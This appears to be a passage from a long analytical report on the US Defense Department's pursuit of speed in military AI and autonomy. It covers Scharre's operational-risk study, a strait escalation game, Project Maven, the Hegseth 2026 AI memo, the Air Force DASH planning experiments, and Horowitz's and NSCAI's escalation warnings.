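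The members also listed "difficult questions" they had discussed. They asked, but did not answer, whether autonomous systems could save the lives of American troops and innocent civilians, and whether the United States could "therefore, be less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives".

Fear of casualties is one reason governments hesitate to use force. Reducing that fear could help a president stop a massacre that would otherwise go on, or make an enemy more inclined to believe an American promise to defend an ally. It could also lead to more wars, or to more risks taken in peacetime, such as sending a drone closer to a rival's coast than any pilot would go. The rival might then shoot it down, assuming that nobody fights over a drone. Other countries with autonomous weapons would be less deterred too, a point missing from the question.

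The board did not mention escalation in its introduction, its chapters on trust and adoption, or its descriptions of the ten projects. It did discuss nuclear escalation in *Seven Defense Priorities*, which it published that December.

### Scharre on operational risk

Four months before the board signed its report, Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, published a much closer study of what could go wrong. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compared weapons that choose their own targets with similar weapons that wait for a person's approval. Scharre belonged to the circle making the case for autonomy. He had briefed the board's study in 2015, and at Work's former think tank he ran a programme on future warfare that took its name, 20YY, from the paper by Work and Brimley.

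For Scharre, controlling a machine meant being able to predict what it would do and to correct it when the prediction failed. Scharre used "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before anyone corrected it. For a weapon, this depends on how dangerous each shot is, how quickly it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to step in.

His main example was a set of weapons that attack radars. They could all use the same sensor and software, and so make the same mistake.

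| Weapon | Who approves each target? | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM, a homing missile | A person | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches an area and dives on a radar | Nobody | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks before firing (hypothetical) | A person | Hours | One |
| Drone that fires by itself (hypothetical) | Nobody | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

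If a military sent out 20 of the drones in the last row with four missiles each, and a software fault made them misidentify friendly radars as hostile, they could hit 80 friendly radars before running out of missiles. Human operators make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. Scharre acknowledged that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he was concerned about how bad a rare failure could be.

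He doubted that testing could remove the risk. Software usually has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which ones were harmful.

Scharre also drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are complicated and "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can react. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Within thirteen seconds, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had acted. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency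 cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another valve stuck open. They were watching the whole time, surrounded by about 2,000 alarms, and did not know which instruments to believe.

This supports the board's point that people struggle to take over from a machine, and extends it to operators who were not distracted by another job. It is still an analogy, because Scharre had almost no record of accidents with autonomous weapons, which he noted "generally do not exist". Press coverage made the paper sound more sweeping than it was. Markoff (2016), in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that Scharre thought such weapons "could be uncontrollable in real-world environments". Scharre called it a misunderstanding that complex systems are unpredictable. They may behave well nearly all the time, and the difficulty is knowing when they won't.

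Unlike the board, Scharre discussed escalation directly. An operator who launches a Harpy has already decided to use force, because the weapon can't come back. A drone can return, so a commander might send one on patrol before any fighting starts. If it is armed and needs no approval to fire, the commander may have delegated "the decision to initiate hostilities itself".

In a tense period, commanders might prefer to send a drone because it puts no pilot at risk, and they might let it fire by itself so that it could react quickly or survive if the enemy jammed its radio link. The drone might then attack a legitimate military target when its commander did not want a fight.

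If the other side had automated its responses as well, such an attack could set off a flash war. Regulators limit stock market flash crashes with circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too quickly. Battlefields have nothing similar, as Scharre later pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018), because no outside authority can suspend a battle.

### An illustration: two navies in a strait

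This example is invented, with numbers chosen for simplicity. Two countries, North and South, each keep a warship in the same strait. Neither wants a war. Each has to decide how its ship will respond to a hostile act, such as jamming or a missile launch. An officer on shore can approve every response, which takes ten minutes, or the ship's computer can respond by itself in ten seconds. A missile takes five minutes to cross the strait.

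The table shows how many responses could follow a hostile act in the first five minutes. It also scores each result for both countries, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | South's officers approve | South's computer responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **North's officers approve** | No responses. North 3, South 3 | At most one, from South. North 1, South 4 |
| **North's computer responds** | At most one, from North. North 4, South 1 | Up to 30. North 2, South 2 |

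If both countries keep their officers in charge, there is time for a phone call after an accident, and both ships are equally exposed to a deliberate attack. If only South automates, its ship is safer and North's is in danger. South's computer might mistake a radar test for an attack and fire, and the missile would land five minutes before North's officers approved a defence.

If South relies on officers, automating raises North's score from 3 to 4. If South has automated, automating raises it from 1 to 2. North does better by automating either way. The same is true for South, so both countries automate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had kept their officers in charge. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

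Now suppose that both have automated and one of North's sailors switches on a jammer by mistake. Ten seconds later South's ship jams back. North's computer treats this as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer, South's computer fires at the ship, and so on. At ten seconds each, 30 responses fit into five minutes, 15 from each side. All of them could happen before the first missile lands and before the officers on shore know that anything is wrong.

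Thirty is an upper limit. The ships would probably run out of missiles first. Programmers could also tell a computer to stop after one or two responses and wait for a person, but each navy might worry that its rival would exploit the pause.

The result also depends on the scores. If both governments fear an accidental war more than they value an advantage, each would rather neither side automate than be the only one that does. If the 3s and 4s in the table are swapped, North does best by relying on officers as long as South does. The two countries could then agree not to automate, if each could check that the other was complying. Checking would be difficult, because a ship that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a change of settings could switch it from one to the other overnight.

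### The case for automating anyway

Work would probably have answered that rivals will automate regardless of what the United States does. In the example, a country that relies on officers while its rival automates gets the worst score, and this was the position Work feared. Restraint by one side shortens the chain of responses from up to 30 to at most one, but at the risk of losing the ship. If Work was right about authoritarian governments, American restraint would have put the United States at a serious disadvantage. He had little evidence for that view, and the same reasoning would lead Chinese or Russian planners to automate because they expected the Americans to.

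The board makes the stronger argument, that people are too slow for some kinds of defence. *Not Enough People to Solve the Cyber Threat*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Work told a Senate subcommittee cyber defence was an area where "we will not be able to solve it with people". He may have been thinking of the number of specialists as much as their speed.

Automatic defence can even slow a crisis down. If a ship's computer shoots down an incoming missile, the captain survives and can take ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. Destroying the missile also gives the other side's computer nothing new to respond to, so the chain can end there, unlike the long chain in the example, which came from computers that struck back.

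The argument from human reaction time therefore supports automatic interception much better than automatic counterattack. The two are harder to separate in cyber and electronic warfare, which Work named as exceptions in March 2016. Jamming a radar both protects one's own aircraft and blinds the opponent, and the board's cyber system could block an attack or target the attacker's machines.

Scharre accepted that autonomous weapons could react faster and keep working when an enemy had cut their communications. He still recommended that people and machines work together "whenever possible", and asked militaries to weigh the disadvantages of keeping a person in the loop against that person's value as a fail-safe who could stop the weapon. Work also favoured teams of people and machines, but he justified keeping people involved mostly by the advantage that skilled American troops would bring.

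## After 2016: the Third Offset label went and the case for speed stayed

James Mattis, President Trump's first Secretary of Defense, asked Robert Work to stay on for a time, and Work remained Deputy Secretary until July 2017. That April, Work signed a short memo that turned part of his argument into a working project.

### Project Maven

The Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, dated 26 April 2017, created a team to apply machine learning to military intelligence. In it, Work wrote that the Pentagon had to "do much more, and move much faster" with AI, which is a call for adoption speed. He also told the team to turn the department's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed", which is closer to decision speed, because commanders who learn something sooner can act on it sooner.

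The team's first job was to deal with the drone video, whose volume had worried the 2012 task force. Software would detect objects in the footage, classify them and alert someone. According to a 2017 account on what is now the Department of War website, the initial list had 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State, and staff had millions of hours of video to get through.

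Work justified Project Maven by pointing to "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but its first use was against an enemy with no air force, and his memo doesn't mention reacting faster than a person can. He gave no figure for how long the analysis took, so there is no baseline in the memo for judging whether Maven made it faster. He did set deadlines for the team, which had to fit its software into existing programmes in 90-day sprints and report to him monthly, with the first report due five days after he signed.

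### How the name disappeared

Nobody seems to have formally ended the Third Offset. In October 2017, *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (Ilachinski, 2017), a paper for the research organisation CNA, still referred to it as a recent Pentagon initiative. Three months later, Mattis published the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), which did not use the name.

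The Pentagon most likely dropped the label for political reasons, since it belonged to the previous administration and its main champion had left. The label had probably also become less useful. Obama's White House would not let the Pentagon describe China as a potential adversary, and officials could use "offset" to discuss the problem indirectly. Mattis's strategy openly named China and Russia as the main long-term competitors, so officials no longer needed a substitute.

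Much of the reasoning stayed the same. Elbridge Colby, an official who led work on the strategy, said that China and Russia had "gone to school" on the American way of war, according to Air University's *DoD Official*. Work had made the same point in January 2015. Colby also spoke of deterring China and Russia without dominance, which is close to Work's view that the United States shouldn't count on a lasting advantage.

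Mattis used "speed of relevance", the phrase people remember from the 2018 strategy, to mean speed in adopting technology rather than speed in combat. In Kaiserslautern American's *National defense strategy a 'Good fit for our times,' Mattis says*, he brings it up while discussing reform of the department's business practices. He then explains that success goes to the country that "better integrates" a technology and "more swiftly adapts its way of fighting", whoever invented it.

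The Pentagon's first AI strategy, dated 2018 and summarised publicly in February 2019, had the same emphasis. Digital Watch's *US Defense Department launches AI strategy* quotes its aim to "accelerate the adoption of AI". Officials planned to use AI to improve military decision-making, but "accelerate" referred to getting the technology into use.

### "Speed wins"

Pete Hegseth signed the current AI strategy on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In the memo, "Speed Wins" heads a list of expectations for the whole department, and Hegseth describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future".

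Most of the orders concern adoption speed. The department must be able to give troops the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give their future users a first demonstration, and officials must rank a longer list of AI projects "by speed and impact". In a speech, Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" and gave his AI office 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, reads the memo as a mandate for "wartime speeds of AI adoption".

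Decision speed is less prominent. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, would use AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) in managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Faster decisions are presumably a goal, though the description doesn't mention them.

Hegseth wanted officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Cycle time could mean how long a force takes to find and hit something, or how long a team takes to release a new version of its software. The second reading seems more likely, since he wanted the figure for all seven projects and some of them have nothing to do with combat. But he also wrote of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", which applies John Boyd's argument about a pilot's manoeuvres to software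 releases. This blurs the distinction the Defense Science Board drew in 2016 between the two kinds of speed.

Hegseth also wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. In AI research it means getting a system to do what its makers intend, but he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. He gave no evidence for the comparison on either reading. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials should remove where they slow things down. In 2016 the Defense Science Board had wanted testing to start earlier and go on longer.

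### What became of the 2016 recommendations

Some of the board's proposals reappeared later in recognisable form, though neither Work's memo nor Hegseth's credits the board. Work cited "numerous studies" in favour of AI, and the board's was probably one of them.

Two later bodies resemble the committee of senior officials that the board proposed. Work gave Maven an "executive steering group" with members from the services, the Joint Staff and the department's lawyers, but the group oversaw only one team. Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" is closer to what the board proposed. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

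The proposal for a permanent group to counter enemy autonomy was less successful. The board later set up a task force on counter-autonomy, which published a summary in 2020. The closest match in the 2026 memo is Swarm Forge, a project in which elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". The memo does not mention a permanent group devoted to countering enemy autonomy.

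Modular software, which both of the board's studies had recommended, made the most progress. Hegseth ordered programme managers to enforce it. The Air Force now owns an interface, called an orchestrator, that lets software from competing companies exchange data.

The Defense Science Board can't follow up on this work under its old name, because Hegseth approved its merger in the same month as his AI memo.

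The Air Force has since run something similar in form to the proposed contest to plan air attacks within an hour. It involved several companies, a common framework and repeated trials, but it dealt with decisions that take minutes.

### The Air Force planning experiments

The DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) provides the best public measurements of whether software speeds up military decisions. Each experiment lasts about two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, work through a simulated conflict while programmers watch them, write software to help, and revise it as the battle managers try it out. In the second and third experiments, the programmers came from six companies and one Air Force unit.

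The software proposes "courses of action", and people choose among them. If the target is a ship, a course of action might name the bomber, its route, the tanker that refuels it and the jamming aircraft that protects it.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Answer a series of battle problems | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
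| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% usable | Under a minute, 97% usable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan in one sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time, by one officer's account |

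In DASH 1, a mixed American and Canadian staff ran a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The colonel in charge said that machine errors were "on par with human error". The order of the runs favors the software a little, because people usually do better the second time, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed.

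DASH 2 produced the most striking figures, and also the most disagreement about them. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the figures of 8 seconds and 16 minutes, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times faster per option. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying "16-fold faster". The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports 30 times more options than human-only teams. These figures may measure different things, such as the software's computing time in one case and the whole team's time in another.

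Claude also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes the software proposing infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. The official account nevertheless says the software was as accurate as people, and the two statements can both be true because people working under time pressure also write many bad plans.

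The time the software saves therefore depends on how much checking people do. Suppose a battle manager needs one minute to check each plan, and 70% of the machine's plans are sound, the rate the official account gives for one tool before a correction that would have raised it above 90%. Checking all ten plans takes just over ten minutes, against 16 for writing three by hand. Stopping at the first sound plan takes about a minute and a half on average, roughly ten times faster than working by hand. But someone who stops there doesn't use the other plans, and officials present having many options as one of the main benefits. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read in that time.

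The DASH 3 results look like an answer to Claude's criticism. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were usable, against 48% of the human ones. Ohlund said that his team saw no "hallucinations", the term for false statements that AI models make up. The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Ohlund volunteered in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

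- The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and most of the people taking part had trained for air operations. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand. The company behind the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The one-minute figure leaves out that work, much as the board's one-hour target in 2016 left out the intelligence work that came first.
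- The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48% describes the human plans in general. The best human team may have done much better than 48%.
- The simulation did not fully include weather. Staff announced its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. Weather was behind the known errors in DASH 2, so the 97% doesn't settle whether the programmers had fixed that kind of mistake.

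Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for real operations. Writing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing a plan that units can carry out, so the 18 minutes saved may matter little if the other 12 steps stay slow.

The next experiment, MASH, began to address that in May 2026 by linking software from different companies, so that one program identified what was going on, the next picked suitable weapons or other means, and a third wrote the courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but that early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes". The figure of five or six tasks in the time of one is the impression of one participant, air battle manager Captain Adam Sochia, in an exercise that the Air Force itself organised, measured and publicised.

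In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley says MASH is needed to "make decisions faster than any adversary", the same claim Work and the board made. The published results count minutes and options, and the Air Force has not reported whether the side with the software won more often, so the claim remains untested by those results. Still, the Pentagon now has numbers for something the 2016 study could only illustrate with credit card checks and cancer software.

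### Surprise, testing and trust

Andrew Ilachinski published two papers for CNA in 2017, one in January, before the Maven memo, and one in October, after it. Like Work, he thought robots would transform war. The first paper, *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), listed decisions on timescales beyond human ability among the benefits of autonomy. Ilachinski also expected autonomous systems to become harder to predict and control as they grew more complex.

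By October Ilachinski was describing an "underappreciation" of the unpredictability of autonomous systems as one of four main gaps in the Pentagon's preparations. He thought a system would be least predictable when it operated alongside other autonomous systems. His main example was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In the second game it played a move so strange that Lee left the room for 15 minutes. The programmers had not written the rules AlphaGo used to choose its moves and could not say what they were. Ilachinski suggested that the Pentagon would know it had entered the "Robotic Age" when a weapon stunned its operator as much as that move had stunned Lee.

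The AlphaGo example is less damning than it sounds, because the surprising move was a good one and AlphaGo won the game. A machine that never surprised anyone would add little to what people already know. But an operator with only seconds to decide can't tell an unexpected good move from a malfunction.

Ilachinski's more practical complaint was about testing. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to check weapons for unexpected behaviour in complex conditions and to show that they work against adversaries who adapt. He judged that existing test methods could do neither, since they relied on closed, scripted settings and treated certification as something a system passes once. Like the Defense Science Board, he wanted repeated tests for systems that learn, though he called the board's 2016 definition of trust "tepid". (He also misread the directive as banning fully autonomous lethal weapons.)

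Ilachinski still wanted the Pentagon to move quickly. He complained that a major programme took an average of 91 months to get from the first study of alternatives to initial use. In about the same period, AI researchers had gone from early experiments with deep learning on graphics chips to beating a world champion at Go. He asked for quicker adoption and far more demanding tests, but left open how to have both. Hegseth's 30-day rule makes this harder. Swapping a new model into existing software is a much smaller job than building a weapon, but 30 days leaves little time to discover how the new model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

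People who used the planning tools have been more positive. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first because planning a battle is "difficult and nuanced". She told Henley that some of the software's proposals were "about 80% solutions", which gave her team a good starting point and increased her trust in the software. Captain Steven Mohan said after DASH 2 that working with the tools could improve performance "without losing operator judgment".

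These favourable quotations come from Air Force publicity, where an officer who hated the software would be unlikely to appear. They also address a narrower worry than Ilachinski's. He was concerned with machines that act by themselves among other machines, whereas the DASH software proposes a plan and waits. A person who knows that a proposal is 80% right can repair it if there is time.

Ilachinski also listed questions that needed research, including how people would "keep pace with an accelerating pace of autonomy-driven operations". The organisers of DASH seem to be moving toward that question. Henley's official account of another round in July 2026, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gave no times. In it, Ohlund said that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". He wanted to give crews ambiguous problems in which they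 must weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer".

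## Escalation warnings and the premise of speed, 2018 to 2026

Work and the Defense Science Board had written about speed mainly as something American forces should have more of. In his 2019 article "When Speed Kills," Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked how a crisis would change if both sides had it, or if each feared that the other soon would.

### How speed could make a crisis worse

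In the article, Horowitz considered two features of lethal autonomous weapons: they may act faster, and people may have less control over what they do. He asked how each could affect arms races, deterrence, crises and escalation during a war. Few such weapons existed to study, so he drew on earlier security research and cases from military history. He also emphasized uncertainty, because a government can't see how a rival has programmed its weapons and may prepare for the worst.

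The argument about speed compares how fast a war moves with how fast a government can decide. Suppose a government needs six hours to gather its leaders, hear the evidence and choose. If its air force can hold out for three days, the leaders have time for twelve such choices, and one of them could be to offer a truce. If a faster enemy could destroy the air force in four hours, they don't have time for even one. They have a strong reason to let machines respond at once, to let officers in the field decide alone, or to attack first. Whichever they pick, the other government also has less time and comes under the same pressure.

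According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has said that fighting at machine speed can let a country win a conflict faster, but can also make it lose faster.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, extended the argument to nuclear weapons. A country that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may fear that it will have no time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces. It might then adopt "launch on warning", firing when sensors report an attack and before anything lands, or authorize field commanders in advance to launch. Hurried people also rely on snap judgments, and Horowitz thinks AI adds a particular danger because they may hand the judgment to the computer.

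In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the equipment had malfunctioned, and he was right. The Soviet system did not use machine learning. A modern version that did would have a further weakness, because its makers have almost no real attacks to train it on and would have to use simulated ones.

When real attacks are rare, even a very good detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that the detector catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days it would report about one real attack and 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be real. An officer with ten minutes can look for other signs of an attack, but one with ten seconds has time only to believe the alarm or ignore it.

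Horowitz argues that a country's willingness to automate depends heavily on how sure it is of its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that is sure of this has little reason to risk using untested software. Automation may be more tempting to countries that see themselves as vulnerable, and he mentions North Korea and Pakistan. If he is right, faster American forces would be most dangerous in a crisis with a nuclear power that already feared for its arsenal.

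He also expanded on Work's argument that autonomous weapons would appeal to authoritarian governments. Dictators often fear coups, and a pilot can turn an aircraft against the regime. With robots, a few loyal operators at a central post could control many weapons. This argument is about motives, and there is no record yet of what such governments do.

### The case that speed could calm a crisis

Horowitz set out the opposing case in the same 2026 article. Faster missiles leave leaders less time between launch and impact, and software that recognises a launch sooner would recover some of that time. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, using software to confirm the launch in one minute, rather than the five that people need, would give leaders 14 minutes to think instead of ten.

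Fast defences may also reduce the reward for striking first. In the earlier example of 40 missiles fired at an air base, a crew that approved each shot could handle only 20, while a computer could handle 30 before the interceptors ran out. Suppose the base has 20 aircraft, every interception works, and each missile that gets through destroys one aircraft. A surprise attack destroys all 20 aircraft if the crew approves each shot, but ten survive and can hit back if the computer runs the defence. The attacker then has less to gain, and the base commander has less need to send the aircraft into battle at the first sign of trouble.

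The weakness in this argument is that fast defences would also protect a country that struck first. If the attacker's computers could shoot down the ten surviving aircraft, a surprise attack would look attractive again. A similar worry helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences in 1972. Fast defence is therefore most likely to calm a crisis when both sides have it and neither can overwhelm the other's.

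Horowitz gave other reasons for doubting the gloomier view. Militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, and the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders dislike arrangements that limit their choices. Countries with nuclear weapons already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war. He granted that the elaborate systems meant to prevent an accidental launch may fail, or even add to the risk.

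In a footnote he foresaw a conflict between cautious militaries and governments that want to adopt AI quickly because they expect wars to be fought at machine speed. That fairly describes Washington since January 2026, where the defence secretary has pressed for quick adoption.

Horowitz reconciles the two cases by describing a life cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. He considers the first stage the most dangerous and counts the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example. He also cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid did worse because they missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully accurate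 indicators contradicted it.

The experiment is relevant to any plan to keep a human on the loop, but its subjects were not commanders in a war. Horowitz thought the evidence on AI and nuclear stability was too thin to support a "strong empirical claim", or even a weak one.

### What three official texts say about speed and danger

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Work was vice chair. The commission published its final report in March 2021. The *Final Report Executive Summary* calls on the United States to "act now to field AI systems". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a summary of the report's fourth chapter, describes the benefits first, including "faster, better, and more relevant decisions", and then the dangers.

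The other two texts date from 2023. In January the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. In February the State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a voluntary set of principles that other countries can endorse.

| Text | Case for speed | Danger | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI commission's final report (2021) | "performance, speed, and discrimination that exceed human capabilities" | "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability" | Public commitments that only people can authorise nuclear weapons; similar pledges from Russia and China |
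| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No general case; exempts some defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from senior review | Failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" | Testing, senior approval, designs that allow human judgment |
| Political Declaration (2023) | None | Accidents, bias and unintended behaviour | Testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves |

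Of the three, only the commission's report makes a general case for speed, and it is also the most concerned with escalation. The two texts from 2023 deal mainly with a country's own systems going wrong, so they would do little to prevent a flash war.

NSCAI expected AI to "increase the pace and automation of warfare across the board", according to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, and warned that this would leave less time and room to calm a conflict down. Horowitz had made a similar argument two years earlier. But the commission blamed the "unchecked global use" of autonomous weapons, a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. "Unchecked" leaves open the possibility that carefully controlled American use adds little to the risk, but two careful countries could still provoke each other, as the navies in the strait example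 do.

The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because it thought promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". Yet it wanted both countries to promise that people would control nuclear weapons, though that promise would also be hard to verify. The best defence of the commission is that leaders have their own reasons to keep nuclear decisions under human control, so they would probably honour such a promise. Later events partly support this. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

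For conventional forces, the commission suggested building "tripwires" into automated systems, which would stop them from escalating in agreed situations until a person stepped in. This is the closest proposal to a circuit breaker for a flash war. But as in the strait example, each navy may suspect the other of switching its tripwire off.

### Where the 2023 texts stand now

The 2023 version of the directive still seems to be in force. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the most recent. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. On 24 July, Tan described the update as pending, and no new version appears to have come out by early December.

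CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed schedule for revision. A yearly review could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them. Small Wars Journal (2026) published "Speed Over Caution", a commentary on the memorandum, but the order to update the directive doesn't determine whether the new version will be stricter or looser.

CSIS also argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Software that proposes hundreds of targets an hour to an officer who approves each in a few seconds could speed up a war as much as an autonomous weapon would, but it might fall outside the directive's strictest reviews.

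In spring 2026, Horowitz put the number of countries endorsing the Political Declaration at sixty. He treats the declaration as a confidence-building measure, a step that rivals take to make accidental war less likely. He may be inclined to think well of it because he worked on military AI in the administration that issued it. The declaration is voluntary, and sixty endorsements are weak evidence that Washington still acts on it.

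He also proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. Governments would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. That would begin to supply the norms for encounters between machines that Work and Brimley had found missing in 2014.

### Work and Horowitz on both sides of the question

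Work had argued for speed as Deputy Secretary, and as vice chair of the commission he endorsed the warning about escalation. In the same year, CNAS published his *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, in which he assumed that militaries would use such weapons and discussed how they should do so.

His position on delegation seems to have softened. In 2016 he said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. In 2021 the commission wrote that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons "will bring substantial military and even humanitarian benefit". The two statements are compatible if a commander decides to use the weapon and the machine only chooses among targets the commander has allowed for. But many people who heard the 2016 promise would have taken it to mean that machines would not choose targets either.

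Horowitz, who had warned about speed, later helped run the policy. By May 2022 he was a Pentagon official, and he told Breaking Defense that the "fundamental approach in the directive remains sound". When the revised directive came out in January 2023, he called it "not a major policy change" and noted that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

His article dealt with crises between states, while the directive he helped revise deals with engagements that operators did not intend. He may have thought that international agreements were a better place to deal with crises than a directive about buying weapons. His 2026 article is consistent with this.

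Scharre, who had also worked on both subjects, wrote a report with Horowitz on AI risks and confidence-building measures. He mentioned it at a CNAS panel (2021) that discussed the commission's chapter on risk, among other topics, the week the commission's report came out.

### Did the case for speed come first?

The commission's report came more than five years after Work's speeches, so it fits the simplest version of the claim that Work and the board set the baseline, in which the documents in favour of speed came first and the warnings were a response to them. The wider debate did not follow that order.

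The 2012 directive and the escalation warning in Work and Brimley's paper both came before Hagel's memo. Scharre published his study of operational risk in February 2016, and *Speed Kills* (Altmann and Sauer 2016) called for "the brakes" on killer robots on 8 April, both before the Defense Science Board signed its second study that June.

Jürgen Altmann, a specialist in military technology at the Technical University of Dortmund, and Frank Sauer, who studies international security at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. So by the time the board completed its most detailed case for speed, its opponents had already published the opposite case, in almost the same words as Horowitz's later title.

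Escalation warnings existed by 2016, but scholars worked them out in detail only after the Pentagon had made its case. One piece of evidence is Altmann and Sauer's statement in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that the effect of autonomous weapons on peace and stability had received "little systematic attention", with some exceptions.

Even where the Pentagon did speak first, that does little to prove that its statements were a baseline from which later writers started. People writing in 2021 may not have paid any attention to them.

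### Did the warnings concede the value of speed?

Officials who write about escalation often begin by granting that speed is useful. NSCAI did so in its summary of chapter 4, and it placed its chapter *AI and Warfare* before the one on risk. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 follows the same order. According to NDTV, the doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It then acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which it does not supply.

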